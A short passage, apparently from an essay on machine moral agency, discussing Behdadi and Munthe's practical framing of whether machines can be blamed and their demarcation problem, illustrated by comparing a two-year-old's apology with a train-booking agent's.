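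Behdadi and Munthe's question is more useful to a company that must decide soon what its program may do. The older question remains, however, because whether there is any point in blaming a machine depends partly on whether it could understand blame, which philosophers were already arguing about. Behdadi and Munthe accept that the old arguments may still be relevant, but they want people to use them to decide how to treat machines rather than to draw up a definition.

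They also raise what they call a *demarcation problem*. A test strict enough to exclude machines from a practice may also exclude some people who belong in it, and loosening the test to admit all of those people may let in some machines. For example, most two-year-olds could not take part in apologising if we required them to understand what they did wrong, but if we required only the right words, the agent that booked the train could take part too. One way round this is to avoid relying on a single test. Parents teach a two-year-old to say sorry because she will later understand what it means, which gives them a reason to include her that does not apply to the booking agent.
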